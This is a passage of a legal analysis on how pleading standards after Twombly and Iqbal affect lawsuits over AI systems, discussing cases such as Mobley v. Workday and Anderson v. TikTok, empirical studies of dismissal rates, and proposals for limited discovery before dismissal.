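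Mobley first had to connect the rejections to Workday's software. He quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward." He had also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Few recruiters read applications at that hour, so Judge Lin could reasonably infer that a machine had made the decision. That inference also helped establish that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made Workday potentially liable as their agent. She said that the maker of a spreadsheet program, by contrast, would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

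Mobley then needed facts suggesting that the software treated protected groups worse. He had applied for more than 100 jobs in different industries and never got past the initial screening. One Hewlett Packard posting listed qualifications that mirrored those of the contract job he already held there. Judge Lin noted that Workday was the "common denominator" and compared his rejections to a single employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him.

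That comparison favors Mobley, because different applicants have different résumés, while any weakness in his would have counted against him every time. The number of rejections also means little without a success rate for other people. If a typical qualified applicant has a 5% chance of passing each screening and the outcomes are independent, about 0.6% of applicants would fail 100 times in a row. If the chance is 2%, about 13% would. Mobley had no way to find out which rate was more accurate. The 1:50 a.m. email is similarly limited as evidence, because software that lawfully rejects everyone without a required license could also send an email at that hour.

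To explain why the software might be biased, he alleged that Workday had trained it on biased data and that it used personality tests on which people with mental health conditions tend to do worse. He cited research on biased algorithms and a hiring tool that Amazon had abandoned after it disadvantaged women. None of this was direct evidence about Workday's system, but Judge Lin held that it was enough when combined with the number and timing of the rejections. Her ruling suggests that research on similar systems can fill a gap in a complaint that already has specific facts, but not that research alone would be enough.

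The same complaint failed on other claims:

| Claim | What Mobley offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disparate impact by race, age and disability | The rejections, their timing, and reasons to suspect the data and tests | Survived |
| Intentional discrimination | An argument that Workday knew about the effects | Dismissed |
| Liability as an employment agency | A bare statement that Workday's systems "source candidates" | Dismissed |
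| Helping employers discriminate, under California law | No named employer that discriminated, and no facts showing that Workday knew of it | Dismissed, with permission to try again |

Judge Lin dismissed the intent claim but said that Mobley could ask to restore it if discovery produced evidence of intent. Discovery on the claim he could support from outside therefore gave him a chance to look for that evidence.

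Judge Lin later relied again on his allegation that Workday's AI was a unified policy when she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday moved to dismiss parts of a later complaint, and Bussing concluded that the resulting order of March 6, 2026 changed little.

### Claims that failed for thin facts

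In *Liu v. Uber* (2021), a driver blamed racial discrimination in passenger ratings for his removal from the platform. The court said it could not infer a disparity "from a single data point," a passage Judge Lin quoted to distinguish Mobley's case. The same law applies to drivers and job applicants, but applicants have many more chances to gather evidence because they can collect a hundred rejections, while a driver normally has one account to lose.

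Knowledge and intent are hard to plead even with money and expert lawyers, as xAI found in its trade-secret suit against OpenAI. Even if Mobley had shown that the company he sued knew of a harmful effect, that would not have been enough, because intentional discrimination requires that the company wanted that effect.

Copyright plaintiffs can often produce a direct example of the harm, but some of their claims depend on what other people did. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers alleged that Anthropic was responsible when users obtained song lyrics from its Claude models. A federal judge in California dismissed that claim in March 2025 because the publishers had not alleged enough facts about infringement by outside users. The claim survived a second motion that October, after the publishers added facts. In April 2025, a judge in New York let the New York Times pursue a similar claim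 against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times had prompted the model with parts of its articles and recorded the text it returned, as Cen and colleagues describe. The March and April rulings reached different results about two weeks apart, which gives some support to the complaint that the standard leaves a lot to the individual judge.

People harmed by a chatbot may have evidence that rejected job applicants lack, because the conversations can remain on their own devices or accounts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son and quoted his exchanges with the company's chatbots in her complaint. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, including product liability claims based on the app's design. The transcripts showed what the product did, so she didn't have to allege how the model worked internally.

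### Deciding about an algorithm nobody had examined

Even a detailed complaint can fail if the law gives the defendant immunity. Immunity may depend on how an algorithm works, but in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024) judges ruled on immunity twice without any evidence about the algorithm.

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying the "Blackout Challenge," in which people film themselves choking until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it on her For You Page, the feed that its software selects for each user. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading and still promoted it to children. In 2022 a district court dismissed the suit under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people post.

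The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed in part in August 2024. The Supreme Court had recently held that a platform engages in its own speech when it compiles other people's posts according to its editorial judgments, but had left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online." The appeals court therefore needed to know which kind TikTok used. It relied on the complaint, which alleged that the algorithm also used age and other demographics, and on a concession by TikTok's lawyers that the algorithm described there was like those the Supreme Court had considered. It concluded that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. The judges said the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

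McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, accepts the court's outcome but not its reasoning, while Goldman, in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, rejects both. The complaint's description of the algorithm helped decide whether Nylah's mother could continue her suit, even though nobody had inspected the code or measured how much Nylah's own viewing influenced what she saw. The 2022 dismissal would have prevented anyone from checking that description in discovery. After the reversal, the description was still an allegation that evidence could contradict.

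### What a sufficient AI complaint contains

These rulings favor plaintiffs who describe a particular system and what it did to them. "The defendant's AI is biased against older workers" is a conclusion, and a judge can disregard it. A complaint is much stronger if it reports the results of a paired test on a named screening tool. Someone who can't run such a test can plead a pattern in their own experience, as Mobley did, with dates, times and copies of the messages.

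The plaintiff also has to connect the harm to the defendant's system rather than to a customer or a human reviewer. The company's marketing can help, because a vendor that has advertised automatic decisions can't easily argue at this stage that people make them all. A complaint should answer the most obvious innocent explanation. For a rejected applicant, the explanation is a lack of qualifications, which Mobley countered with the Hewlett Packard posting. For an author, it may be that the model learned the passage from a quotation elsewhere, so a long, rarely quoted extract makes the best exhibit.

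Each claim needs its own facts, and plaintiffs do better to begin with claims they can support with evidence from outside the company. A disparate impact claim doesn't require evidence of the company's intent, and the UnitedHealth patients could rely on the insurer's written promise. A claim about intent or knowledge needs more, such as a dated warning the company received or a former employee's account of a specific test. A plaintiff without such evidence can leave that claim out at first and ask to add it if discovery provides support.

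## What studies of dismissal rates found

*Twombly* and *Iqbal* gave defendants a new way to end a suit before discovery, and researchers soon began counting how often it worked. *The Twiqbal Puzzle and Empirical Study of Civil Procedure* (Engstrom 2013) lists about twenty studies. People cite them for opposite conclusions, often because they have different questions in mind: whether judges dismissed more claims, whether people with valid claims lost their chance at discovery, and whether the surviving cases were stronger, as they should be if the rule filters well. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first question and much less on the other two.

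### Counts of written opinions

In 2010 Patricia Hatamyar, who now writes as Patricia Hatamyar Moore, published a count of 1,039 rulings from Westlaw, a commercial database of court opinions. Judges granted the motion to dismiss in full in 46% of rulings before *Twombly*, 48% between the two decisions, and 56% just after *Iqbal*. Only 173 of the rulings came after *Iqbal*, all from the first three months, so she repeated the count with rulings from the full year after *Iqbal*. *An Updated Quantitative Study of Iqbal's Impact on 12(b)(6) Motions* (Moore 2012) covers 1,326 cases decided between May 2005 and May 2010.

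| Ruling on the motion | Before *Twombly* (444 cases) | Between the decisions (422) | Year after *Iqbal* (460) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denied | 26% | 23% | 17% |
| Granted in part | 28% | 30% | 22% |
| Granted in full, with permission to amend | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| Granted in full, without permission to amend | 40% | 39% | 40% |

Nearly all of the increase in full grants came from grants that let the plaintiff amend the complaint and file it again. The share of final grants stayed at about 40%.

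Moore also reports that a final grant became 1.75 times as likely relative to a denial, after adjusting for the court, the type of case and whether the plaintiff had a lawyer. This is consistent with the table because it compares only those two outcomes. Before *Twombly* there were 178 final grants and 115 denials, or about 1.5 grants for each denial. After *Iqbal* there were 184 and 77, or about 2.4. The ratio rose because outright denials became rarer, while judges were no more likely than before to grant the whole motion for good.

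The change was larger in constitutional civil rights cases. Among plaintiffs with lawyers, full grants rose from 41% to 64%, although the 64% comes from only 53 cases. Kendall Hannon's 2008 study, which covered the first months after *Twombly*, found a rise from 41.7% to 52.9% in civil rights cases and little change in other cases. Joseph Seiner found a rise from 54.2% to 64.6% in 124 disability discrimination cases, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

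Westlaw doesn't contain every ruling, and judges may be more likely to write up a dismissal than a denial. *Locking the Doors to Discovery?* (Gelbach 2012) describes a check in which researchers searched for a few dozen known orders from each of three courts. They found 87% of the orders from eastern Arkansas but only 18% from Kansas. Moore's search for older cases also required the phrase "no set of facts," so it may have favored judges who applied the lenient *Conley* rule. She replies that nearly every judge of that period cited *Conley* or something like it, and that her figures match a count that did not depend on Westlaw.

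### Counts from court dockets

The other count came from the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. In *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal*, Cecil, Cort and colleagues (2011) used court records from 23 districts that handle about half of all federal civil suits. They left out cases involving prisoners or people without lawyers.

Defendants filed a motion to dismiss within 90 days of the start of a suit in 4.0% of 49,443 suits in 2005–06 and 6.2% of 52,925 suits in 2009–10. In a separate set of rulings, judges granted at least part of the motion in 65.9% of 700 rulings from the first half of 2006 and 75.0% of 1,221 rulings from the first half of 2010.

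About half of that nine-point increase came from the housing crash. Rulings in suits over mortgages and other loans rose from 17 to 235, and in 2010 judges granted 92% of those motions at least in part, often because the plaintiff had not met a requirement of a lending statute. Without these suits, the rate rose from 66.3% to 71.0%. As in Moore's data, the increase was in grants with permission to amend, which went from 20.9% to 35.3% of all rulings. Grants without permission fell from 45.0% to 39.7%. After adjusting for the court, the type of case and earlier amendments, Cecil and colleagues found a statistically significant increase only in the loan cases. (A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large.)

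Because an amended complaint can also be dismissed, the Center followed 543 cases in which judges had given plaintiffs permission to amend. Gelbach reports that plaintiffs amended in 347 of them, and defendants filed another motion in 209 of those. Counting these later rounds, defendants won at least part of what they sought in 56.4% of the 2006 cases and 62.7% of the 2010 cases. Again, the loan cases explain much of the difference. Defendants' success rate barely changed in employment discrimination cases or in the large group of contract, injury and other suits. In civil rights cases it rose from 60.3% to 68.1%, but with 156 cases in 2006 and 191 in 2010, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

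A defendant who wins "at least part" of a motion can also gain very little, because if a judge strikes two of five claims, the plaintiff still gets discovery on the other three. Engstrom complains that only three of the studies measured dismissals that removed a plaintiff from the case entirely without permission to amend. A rough estimate from the Center's figures is that these made up about 17% of rulings in both years. Scott Dodson's 2012 study counted each claim separately. But Dodson apparently sampled cases rather than claims, and claims in the same case tend to win or lose together, so the sample provides less information than its size suggests.

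In *Twombly and Iqbal's Measure*, Hoffman objects to how people read the Center's report. Failing to find a significant increase doesn't show that there was none, and several samples were small. In employment discrimination, for example, grants rose from 67.4% of 95 rulings to 70.6% of 119. In a simple comparison of samples that size, a real ten-point increase would be statistically significant only a little more than a third of the time. Hoffman adds that demanding strong proof protects against blaming the Supreme Court for a change it didn't cause, but makes it easier to miss a real one.

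His own main claim, that plaintiffs became twice as likely to face a motion, is too strong. It relies on an adjusted estimate that rose from 2.9% to 5.8% for injury suits in a few districts where such motions are rare. The corresponding estimate rose from 7.1% to 10.1% for contract suits, and only from 11.7% to 12.7% for civil rights suits. His suspicion that the Center missed motions is better supported. Its earlier studies had found them in 13–15% of cases, and the 90-day limit may explain only part of the difference.

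The two ways of counting agree fairly well once they cover similar plaintiffs. When Moore removed people without lawyers, she found that judges had denied 34% of motions in 2006, the same as in the Center's data. For early 2010, she found 27% and the Center found 25%. This suggests that Westlaw distorts the overall rate less than critics feared. It also means that the two studies reached different conclusions largely because they included different cases. The Center excluded people without lawyers, who lose these motions far more often, and rulings based on officials' immunity from suit, an issue central to *Iqbal*.

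### Why the grant rate misleads

A grant rate is the share of motions that judges grant, and a new rule can change both the number granted and the number decided. Gelbach points out that plaintiffs and defendants respond to a stricter standard, as judges do. Some plaintiffs decide not to sue, some defendants file motions they would not have filed before, and some disputes that would have settled now go to a judge, or the reverse. The cases that judges rule on afterward therefore differ from the ones they ruled on before, a distortion called a selection effect.

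Gelbach illustrates the defendant's side with an example in which early dismissal of a suit would save a company $250,000 and a motion to dismiss costs $26,000. With a 10% chance of winning, the motion saves $25,000 on average, so the company doesn't file it. If a stricter rule raises the chance to 14%, the average saving rises to $35,000 and the company files. If 1,000 companies are in the same position, all of them now file, and judges dismiss about 140 suits that would previously have gone on to discovery. Judges deny the other 860 motions, which lowers the overall grant rate.

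An invented example shows how the dismissal rate can stay the same while valid claims disappear. For simplicity, it assumes that nobody settles. Under the old rule, 60 people with valid claims and 60 with baseless ones sue. Under the stricter rule, ten from each group decide not to sue, and defendants move to dismiss more of the remaining complaints, including many valid ones they would previously have answered.

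| | Old rule | Stricter rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid claims filed | 60 | 50 |
| Baseless claims filed | 60 | 50 |
| Motions to dismiss | 60 | 80 |
| Motions granted | 30 (5 valid claims, 25 baseless) | 40 (12 valid claims, 28 baseless) |
| Grant rate | 50% | 50% |
| Valid claims reaching discovery | 55 | 38 |
| Baseless claims reaching discovery | 35 | 22 |

The grant rate stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at that rate would miss that 17 fewer valid claims reach discovery. Courts dismiss seven more valid claims, and those dismissals appear in court records, although the records don't show that the claims were valid. The other ten claims aren't in the records because nobody filed them.

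In real data, the grant rate could just as easily rise or fall. Gelbach (2014), in *Can the Dark Arts of the Dismal Science Shed Light*, therefore argues that a change in the rate alone generally can't be used to tell how judges' behavior changed. This undercuts both those who treat the flat rate in employment cases as proof that *Iqbal* did no harm and those who treat the rise in civil rights cases as proof that it did.

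### Gelbach's lower bounds

Nobody can observe how the same case would have ended under both rules, so Gelbach calculates the smallest share of contested cases in which the change could have left the plaintiff worse off. He counts a plaintiff as worse off if a judge granted at least part of the motion to dismiss under the new rule and the plaintiff would have reached discovery or a settlement under the old rule.

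The calculation subtracts the number of motions judges granted under the old rule from the number they granted under the new one, then divides by the number filed under the new rule. In the invented example, that is 40 minus 30, divided by 80, or 12.5%. The true share could be higher. Suppose four of the 20 people who do not sue under the new rule would have lost a motion even under the old one. Then only 26 of the 40 new dismissals would have happened anyway, and the stricter rule caused 14 rather than 10.

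For real cases, Gelbach combined the Center's count of motions with its figures on how often defendants won at least in part. He excluded loan cases. He also excluded disability cases because Congress had broadened the disability law in 2008.

| Type of suit | Motions filed, 2005–06 and 2009–10 | Defendant won at least partly, 2006 and 2010 | Smallest share of contested cases in which the plaintiff was worse off |
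| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract, injury and other | 1,241 and 1,968 | 55.2% and 56.3% | 21.5% |
| Employment discrimination | 262 and 349 | 60.9% and 61.1% | 15.4% |
| Civil rights | 376 and 454 | 60.3% and 68.1% | 18.1% |

In the first row, defendants won about 685 of 1,241 motions (55.2%) and about 1,108 of 1,968 (56.3%). The difference is 423 wins, or 21.5% of the 1,968 motions. Almost all of it comes from the larger number of motions rather than the one-point change in the success rate. By this estimate, the new standard was responsible for at least 38% of the motions that defendants won in these suits (423 of 1,108).

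The percentages are smaller when measured against all suits, because most suits never faced a motion in their first 90 days. The 423 cases are about 1.1% of the 39,288 suits in that group. The share is about 1.4% for employment discrimination and 2.2% for civil rights. These figures exclude any plaintiffs who never sued, or who settled for less because their position was weaker.

The Center's researchers did not accept the calculation, and Joe Cecil told Gelbach that the two sets of data were "too inconsistent to yield a valid estimate of a combined effect." One set covers newly filed suits and the other covers rulings from a six-month window. Many of the 2010 rulings came in suits that began before *Iqbal*. Gelbach would have preferred to follow one group of suits from start to finish, but he thought the mismatch was unlikely to matter much because judges usually decide these motions early.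 *Can We Learn Anything About Pleading Changes from Existing Data?* (Gelbach 2015) defends the estimates against Cecil and Engstrom and argues that imperfect data can still be useful.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that *Twombly* and *Iqbal* caused the entire increase in motions. A recession began between the two periods, and the decisions took effect in every federal court at once, leaving no unaffected federal courts for comparison. Growth in litigation can't explain the increase in the first row, because the number of suits in that group fell slightly. A shift between contract, injury and other suits can't explain it either. If each kind had drawn motions at its 2005–06 rate, the suits of 2009–10 would have produced about 1,250 motions rather than 1,968. But the recession may have changed the suits within each kind. If half of the 727 extra motions were unrelated to the decisions,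 and defendants would have won those at the old rate, the lower bound falls from 21.5% to about 11%. That is still a real effect, but calling the figure a bound implies more certainty than the data can support.

### Complaints written before the rule changed

In his 2013 study, William Hubbard avoided one source of distortion, plaintiffs' reactions to *Twombly*, by looking at suits filed before the decision but ruled on afterward. These complaints should have been the most vulnerable to dismissal, because plaintiffs wrote them for the old rule. An early version of the study, quoted by Moore, concluded that "Twombly caused no legal change." Hubbard's 2017 study of the two decisions also found little effect.

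This is good evidence about what judges did with existing complaints in the first year. Engstrom notes two limits. All the rulings in the 2013 study came before *Iqbal*, when many judges were unsure whether *Twombly* applied outside antitrust law. The design also leaves out people who never sued, who are the main concern of the rule's critics. Most of the complaints in Hannon's study also predated *Twombly*, yet it found the eleven-point rise in civil rights cases. So even comparisons that largely avoid the problem of who chose to sue have not produced a consistent answer for the group that critics worry about most.

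Hubbard's result fits his view that lawyers plead detailed facts whatever the rule requires. A survey by the Center, which Moore summarizes, partly supports him. Only 7.2% of employment lawyers who represented plaintiffs said a judge had dismissed one of their cases under the new standard, but 94.2% said they now put more facts in their complaints. They evidently had those facts or could get them, which fits Hubbard's account, but they had not been pleading everything they knew. The change also made more work for them, since 74.6% had answered motions that defendants might not have filed before.

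The survey can't resolve the objection about people who don't have the facts to add to a complaint. If a lawyer turns such a person away, the case won't appear in a survey of lawyers' cases, a database of opinions or a docket. Hubbard could therefore be right about the complaints lawyers file and still miss most of the harm.

Plaintiffs' lawyers may also have changed which claims they bring. Engstrom describes early results from Christina Boyd and colleagues suggesting that the average suit contained significantly fewer legal claims after *Twombly*. Lawyers may have dropped unnecessary claims, or they may have given up claims they could have supported after discovery.

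Cecil and colleagues cite a series of early dismissals that appeals courts reversed, along with a growing body of decisions telling trial judges to apply the standard cautiously. The reversals show that trial judges sometimes dismissed cases they should have let proceed, but not how often, because plaintiffs with stronger complaints are more likely to pay for an appeal.

### Whether good claims were lost

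None of the counts described so far can distinguish valid claims from baseless ones. Gelbach calls plaintiffs "negatively affected" if they did worse under the new rule, and he says he could as easily have named the category after the defendants who did better. If all 423 of the affected contract, injury and other suits were baseless, the rule worked exactly as the Supreme Court intended, but the dismissal rate would be the same if most were valid and the rule did serious damage.

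Alexander Reinert tried to judge quality more directly by studying suits from the 1990s that trial judges had dismissed for failing to state a claim and appeals courts had then revived. He regarded these as similar to the suits that judges would dismiss for good after *Iqbal*. The revived suits were as likely to succeed as civil suits in general, which suggests that thin complaints were not mostly worthless.

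Cecil and colleagues caution that the result depends on whether these suits are comparable to all civil suits, most of which never faced a motion to dismiss. The revived suits were also probably stronger than the average dismissed suit, since the plaintiff thought the case worth appealing and a panel of judges agreed. Reinert's study is convincing evidence that some complaints a strict judge would reject have merit, but it can't show how many of the suits that judges dismissed after *Iqbal* did.

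Gelbach asks whether the rule did the most harm where the defendant holds the evidence, but says his data can't answer that. He also leaves open whether the blocked suits were the ones in which discovery would have been especially expensive, which was the Supreme Court's reason for raising the standard. The studies sort suits by legal category, and a category such as employment discrimination includes both workers who have a manager's incriminating email and workers who have only a suspicion.

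### Whether the surviving cases improved

If judges can recognize weak cases from the complaint alone, the cases they let through should be stronger on average, and defendants should win less often at summary judgment, which comes after discovery. Gelbach proposed testing this prediction. Engstrom reports that in the preliminary results for job discrimination and contract cases, the rate at which defendants won summary judgment had not changed. He thinks this calls into question how well judges can screen cases on the complaint.

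The invented example shows how a rule can block many baseless suits while barely raising the share of valid claims among those that proceed. Under the old rule, 55 of the 90 claims that reach discovery are valid, or 61%. Under the stricter rule, 38 of 60 are, or 63%. The stricter rule keeps out 13 baseless claims, but also 17 valid ones.

The flat rate has other possible explanations. Settlements also determine which cases reach summary judgment, so those cases may not be typical of the ones that survived dismissal. The expected change may also be small. If the two decisions removed only one or two suits in every hundred, even an excellent filter might lower defendants' success rate by only a few points, and a study would need a large sample to detect that. The early result counts against the claim that the stricter standard greatly improved the cases going forward, but it doesn't rule out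 a modest improvement.

### How far the results apply to AI cases

None of these studies specifically sampled AI cases, and nearly all of their data come from 2005 to 2010. Their legal categories only partly match today's AI disputes. Mobley's suit against Workday would count as employment discrimination, a category in which defendants' success rate hardly changed. Copyright suits made up about 6% of the Center's "other" group, and the Center published no separate results for them. A publisher who can extract its own articles from a model is in a very different position from most plaintiffs in either category.

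The findings about defendants' behavior probably apply least to AI cases. In the Center's data, only about one suit in sixteen drew a motion to dismiss in its first 90 days, even after *Iqbal*. A large AI developer has much more at stake. If discovery would cost it $10 million and a motion costs $100,000, a 1% chance of success is enough to justify the motion. Such a company would file under almost any standard, so the increase in motions behind Gelbach's estimates is unlikely to be the main effect in AI cases. A stricter standard would matter more by changing how judges rule on motions to dismiss and by discouraging people from suing.

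Where a plaintiff sues may matter a good deal. Cecil and colleagues estimated how often judges in different courts would grant a motion to dismiss an ordinary injury complaint that hadn't been amended. In the Northern District of California, where Mobley sued, judges would grant 61% of such motions with permission to amend and 23% without it. In the Southern District of New York, they would grant 28% with permission and 54% without. These estimates are old and don't concern AI, but permission to amend is valuable to a plaintiff who is still collecting facts from outside. Mobley and the music publishers suing Anthropic both lost at first in California, added facts, and then got claims past a motion to dismiss.

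People without lawyers, whom the Center's reassuring averages leave out, fared worst. In Moore's 2010 study, judges granted 67% of motions to dismiss their claims before *Twombly* and 85% after *Iqbal*, counting grants with permission to amend. Her later study found that, with other factors held constant, a final dismissal, relative to a denial, was more than five times as likely for them as for plaintiffs with lawyers. Some of that gap must reflect weaker claims, since lawyers turn weak cases down. But someone whom a screening tool rejected for a modest job may not find a lawyer even with a good claim, because the possible award is small and an expert is expensive.

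## Proposals for limited discovery before a case is dismissed

The dismissal studies could not show how many plaintiffs lost because the defendant held the facts their complaints lacked. To help such plaintiffs, several legal scholars have proposed keeping the plausibility standard but letting the plaintiff see a few specific records, or question a witness or two, before the judge decides whether to dismiss the case.

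Malveaux (2010), in *Salvaging Civil Rights Claims*, calls limited discovery before dismissal "plausibility discovery" and gives judges a procedure for ordering it under the existing rules. Dodson (2010), in *New Pleading, New Discovery*, would add new limits to protect defendants and would allow such discovery even before a lawsuit, as some states already do. Hartnett (2010), in *Taming Twombly, Even After Iqbal*, argues that discovery can continue while a motion to dismiss is pending. Gelbach, who estimated how many plaintiffs the stricter pleading standard harmed, would add limited discovery to the federal rules through two new rules, 12(j) and 12(k), which he drafts in *Codifying Plausibility Discovery*.

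| Proposal | What the plaintiff must show | What opens | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malveaux | A diligent investigation, missing facts that the defendant mainly controls, and a reasonable chance of finding them | Only the facts needed to make the claim plausible | After the motion to dismiss, before the ruling |
| Dodson | A need for facts that the defendant holds | Narrow discovery with controls on cost | Before the suit, or before the ruling |
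| Hartnett | A specific allegation that discovery will probably support | Discovery aimed at that allegation | While the motion is pending |
| Proposed Rule 12(k) | No other reasonable way to get the information, which would complete the complaint | Limited discovery on the allegations the defendant challenges | After the motion to dismiss |

Samuel Issacharoff and Geoffrey Miller would require the defendant to disclose key facts before it could seek dismissal. This would help plaintiffs who don't know what to ask for, such as the authors who learned of Meta's internal catalogs only from a hyperlink. But someone other than the defendant would need to decide which facts are key, because otherwise the defendant could disclose only harmless ones.

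A party that has to produce records in a US lawsuit normally pays to find and hand them over. Malveaux's procedure and Gelbach's draft would not change that, so a developer would pay for an early search even if the search found nothing. Dodson's version would limit defendants' costs.

### What judges can already order

Filing a motion to dismiss does not automatically stop discovery. Congress created an automatic pause for securities fraud suits in 1995, which Hartnett reasons would have been unnecessary if every such motion already paused discovery. Outside those suits, a defendant has to ask for a pause and show good cause. A judge can take six months to a year to rule on the motion, and a plaintiff who obtains records in that time can add them to the complaint.

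Hartnett also separates two questions that judges tend to merge: whether the known facts make it plausible that the defendant broke the law, and whether they make it plausible that a search would find evidence of it. Criminal courts already treat these differently, since evidence too weak to convict someone can still justify a search warrant. Similarly, a job applicant's 20 unusually fast rejections may be too little evidence to infer age discrimination but enough to justify checking the software's pass rates by age.

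Under Malveaux's procedure, the judge first asks whether the defendant has exclusive or primary control of the missing facts, such as a company's motives, secret agreements or companywide statistics. The plaintiff explains what she tried before suing and why it failed. The judge then postpones ruling on the motion to dismiss, because dismissing the case may end the judge's power to order discovery. The two sides draft a discovery plan limited to the missing facts, the plaintiff amends the complaint, and the judge rules on the new version. Malveaux points out that judges already allow narrow early discovery on other preliminary questions, such as whether the court has jurisdiction.

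Early evidence can also favor the defendant. In *Kregler v. City of New York*, a former firefighter claimed that the city had retaliated against him for his speech. The judge thought the complaint would "barely survive" and expected full discovery to cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and leave the court with the same basic question. Instead, he held a hearing, considered documents and the plaintiff's testimony, and dismissed the case.

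Few judges seem to have followed this example. In March 2026, Gelbach searched Westlaw for "plausibility discovery" and found the term in only 14 district court cases and no appeals court cases. A search for "class discovery," the early discovery on whether plaintiffs can sue as a group, found 2,945. The first search would miss cases where judges allowed plausibility discovery without using the term. But the 14 cases it found are discouraging. Gelbach writes in a note that courts in seven of them denied such discovery or described it as generally unavailable, but the note lists twelve. Six of the twelve come from the Northern District of California, where Mobley sued Workday.

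That court has to follow the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which said in *Mujica v. AirScan* (2014) that allowing discovery whenever a complaint is implausible is "simply incompatible" with *Twombly* and *Iqbal*. The Eleventh Circuit took a similar position in 2013. Both courts could rely on *Iqbal*, where the Supreme Court wrote that because the complaint was deficient, the plaintiff was "not entitled to discovery, cabined or otherwise."

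Malveaux replies that Iqbal wanted the Court to relax the pleading standard in exchange for limited discovery later, whereas plausibility discovery gives a plaintiff the means to meet the standard. Hartnett adds that Iqbal was suing senior officials who claimed immunity, which is meant to spare them from litigation as well as damages. He also notes that a judge has discretion to allow discovery even though a plaintiff may have no right to it. These are reasonable readings of *Iqbal*, but both scholars published them before *Mujica*. A judge in California could perhaps avoid that ruling by ordering discovery before deciding whether the complaint is plausible, as Malveaux recommends, but few judges are likely to take the risk.

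Even where judges may allow discovery before deciding whether to dismiss a case, plaintiffs can't count on getting it. Hartnett acknowledges that appeals courts can rarely review these decisions. An order allowing or pausing discovery usually can't be appealed immediately, and an appeals court that agrees the complaint was implausible is very unlikely to reverse because discovery was paused. Dodson thought in 2010 that the chance of a judge allowing relatively unconstrained early discovery was "extremely slim." Gelbach's search suggests Dodson was about right, and that result is the main reason Gelbach wants a formal rule.

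### How proposed Rules 12(j) and 12(k) would work

Rule 12(j) would apply when a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim as implausible. The defendant would have to list every factual allegation it considers conclusory or implausible. It would have to admit each one, deny it, or state that it doesn't know enough to do either. The judge would have to accept as true any allegation for which the defendant failed to do this.

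A company that knows the central allegation is true could not honestly deny it, and admitting it would defeat the motion. Gelbach therefore expects such companies to make few admissions and instead stop filing these motions, which would send their cases into ordinary discovery.

Rule 12(k) would then let the plaintiff request limited discovery on each listed allegation, subject to three conditions:

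- The information is relevant, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case, as in ordinary discovery.
- The plaintiff could not get it, or something equivalent, by other means without undue hardship.
- The plaintiff cannot plead the allegation in enough detail now, but could do so with the information.

If the request meets these conditions, the judge must grant it or order a suitable alternative, with two exceptions. If the complaint is already sufficient, the judge can deny the motion to dismiss without ordering discovery. The judge can also refuse discovery if nothing reasonably available would meet the conditions. The plaintiff's time to amend the complaint stops running while the judge considers the request. After the limited discovery, the plaintiff can file an amended complaint, and the defendant can answer it or move to dismiss again.

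If judges took the third condition literally, it would partly recreate the catch-22. A plaintiff can't know whether the information would complete the complaint without seeing it, because it might show that the suspicion was wrong. A better reading is that the information must be enough to complete the complaint if it shows what the plaintiff alleges.

The conditions also test the plaintiff's need for the information more than the strength of the suspicion. A person with only a hunch can easily show that the defendant holds all the evidence. Proportionality provides some protection because the judge must weigh the discovery's likely benefit against its burden. A lawyer who signs a complaint must also have a good-faith basis for it. But the draft would be easier to defend if it included Malveaux's condition that the discovery have a reasonable chance of success.

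Gelbach applies the draft to *Twombly*. The telephone companies would have had to say whether they had agreed not to compete. The plaintiffs might then have questioned Richard Notebaert, the head of one of the companies, who had said that competing in another company's territory could earn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right." If he had known of an agreement, a short deposition might have revealed it. If the judge had refused the deposition, the case would still have been dismissed, but only after the judge had considered limited discovery.

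### Palin v. New York Times

In 2017, after a gunman shot a Republican congressman, the New York Times published an unsigned editorial that said "the link to political incitement was clear" in the 2011 shooting of Gabrielle Giffords, a Democratic congresswoman. The editorial referred to a map from Sarah Palin's political committee that had put crosshairs over Giffords's district. Nobody had established such a link, and the Times soon issued corrections. Palin sued for defamation.

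A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Times argued that Palin had not identified any person who wrote the editorial with that state of mind. Because the editorial was unsigned, she could hardly have identified such a person without a source inside the newspaper.

Judge Jed Rakoff called the plausibility of Sarah Palin's defamation complaint against the New York Times a "close question" and ordered the paper to produce whoever had written the editorial at issue. He gave the two sides' lawyers 90 minutes in total to question the witness. James Bennet, the editorial page editor, described how he had written the editorial and said he had not known of earlier articles reporting no established link between a map from Palin's political action committee and the 2011 Tucson shooting. Judge Rakoff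 found an honest mistake more plausible than actual malice and dismissed the case.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed him in 2019. It held that the hearing was improper at this stage and that a judge who relies on evidence from outside the complaint must apply the rules for summary judgment, under which a jury decides whether to believe a witness. But it also held that Palin's proposed amended complaint was plausible, and that complaint relied heavily on facts she had learned from about an hour of Bennet's testimony.

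The ruling shows that after early discovery, the plaintiff should put what she learned into an amended complaint, and the judge should assess that complaint in the usual way. It also illustrates an oddity in current law that Gelbach points out. At this stage, a judge can dismiss a complaint by speculating about an innocent explanation, but cannot dismiss it after hearing a witness give that explanation under oath.

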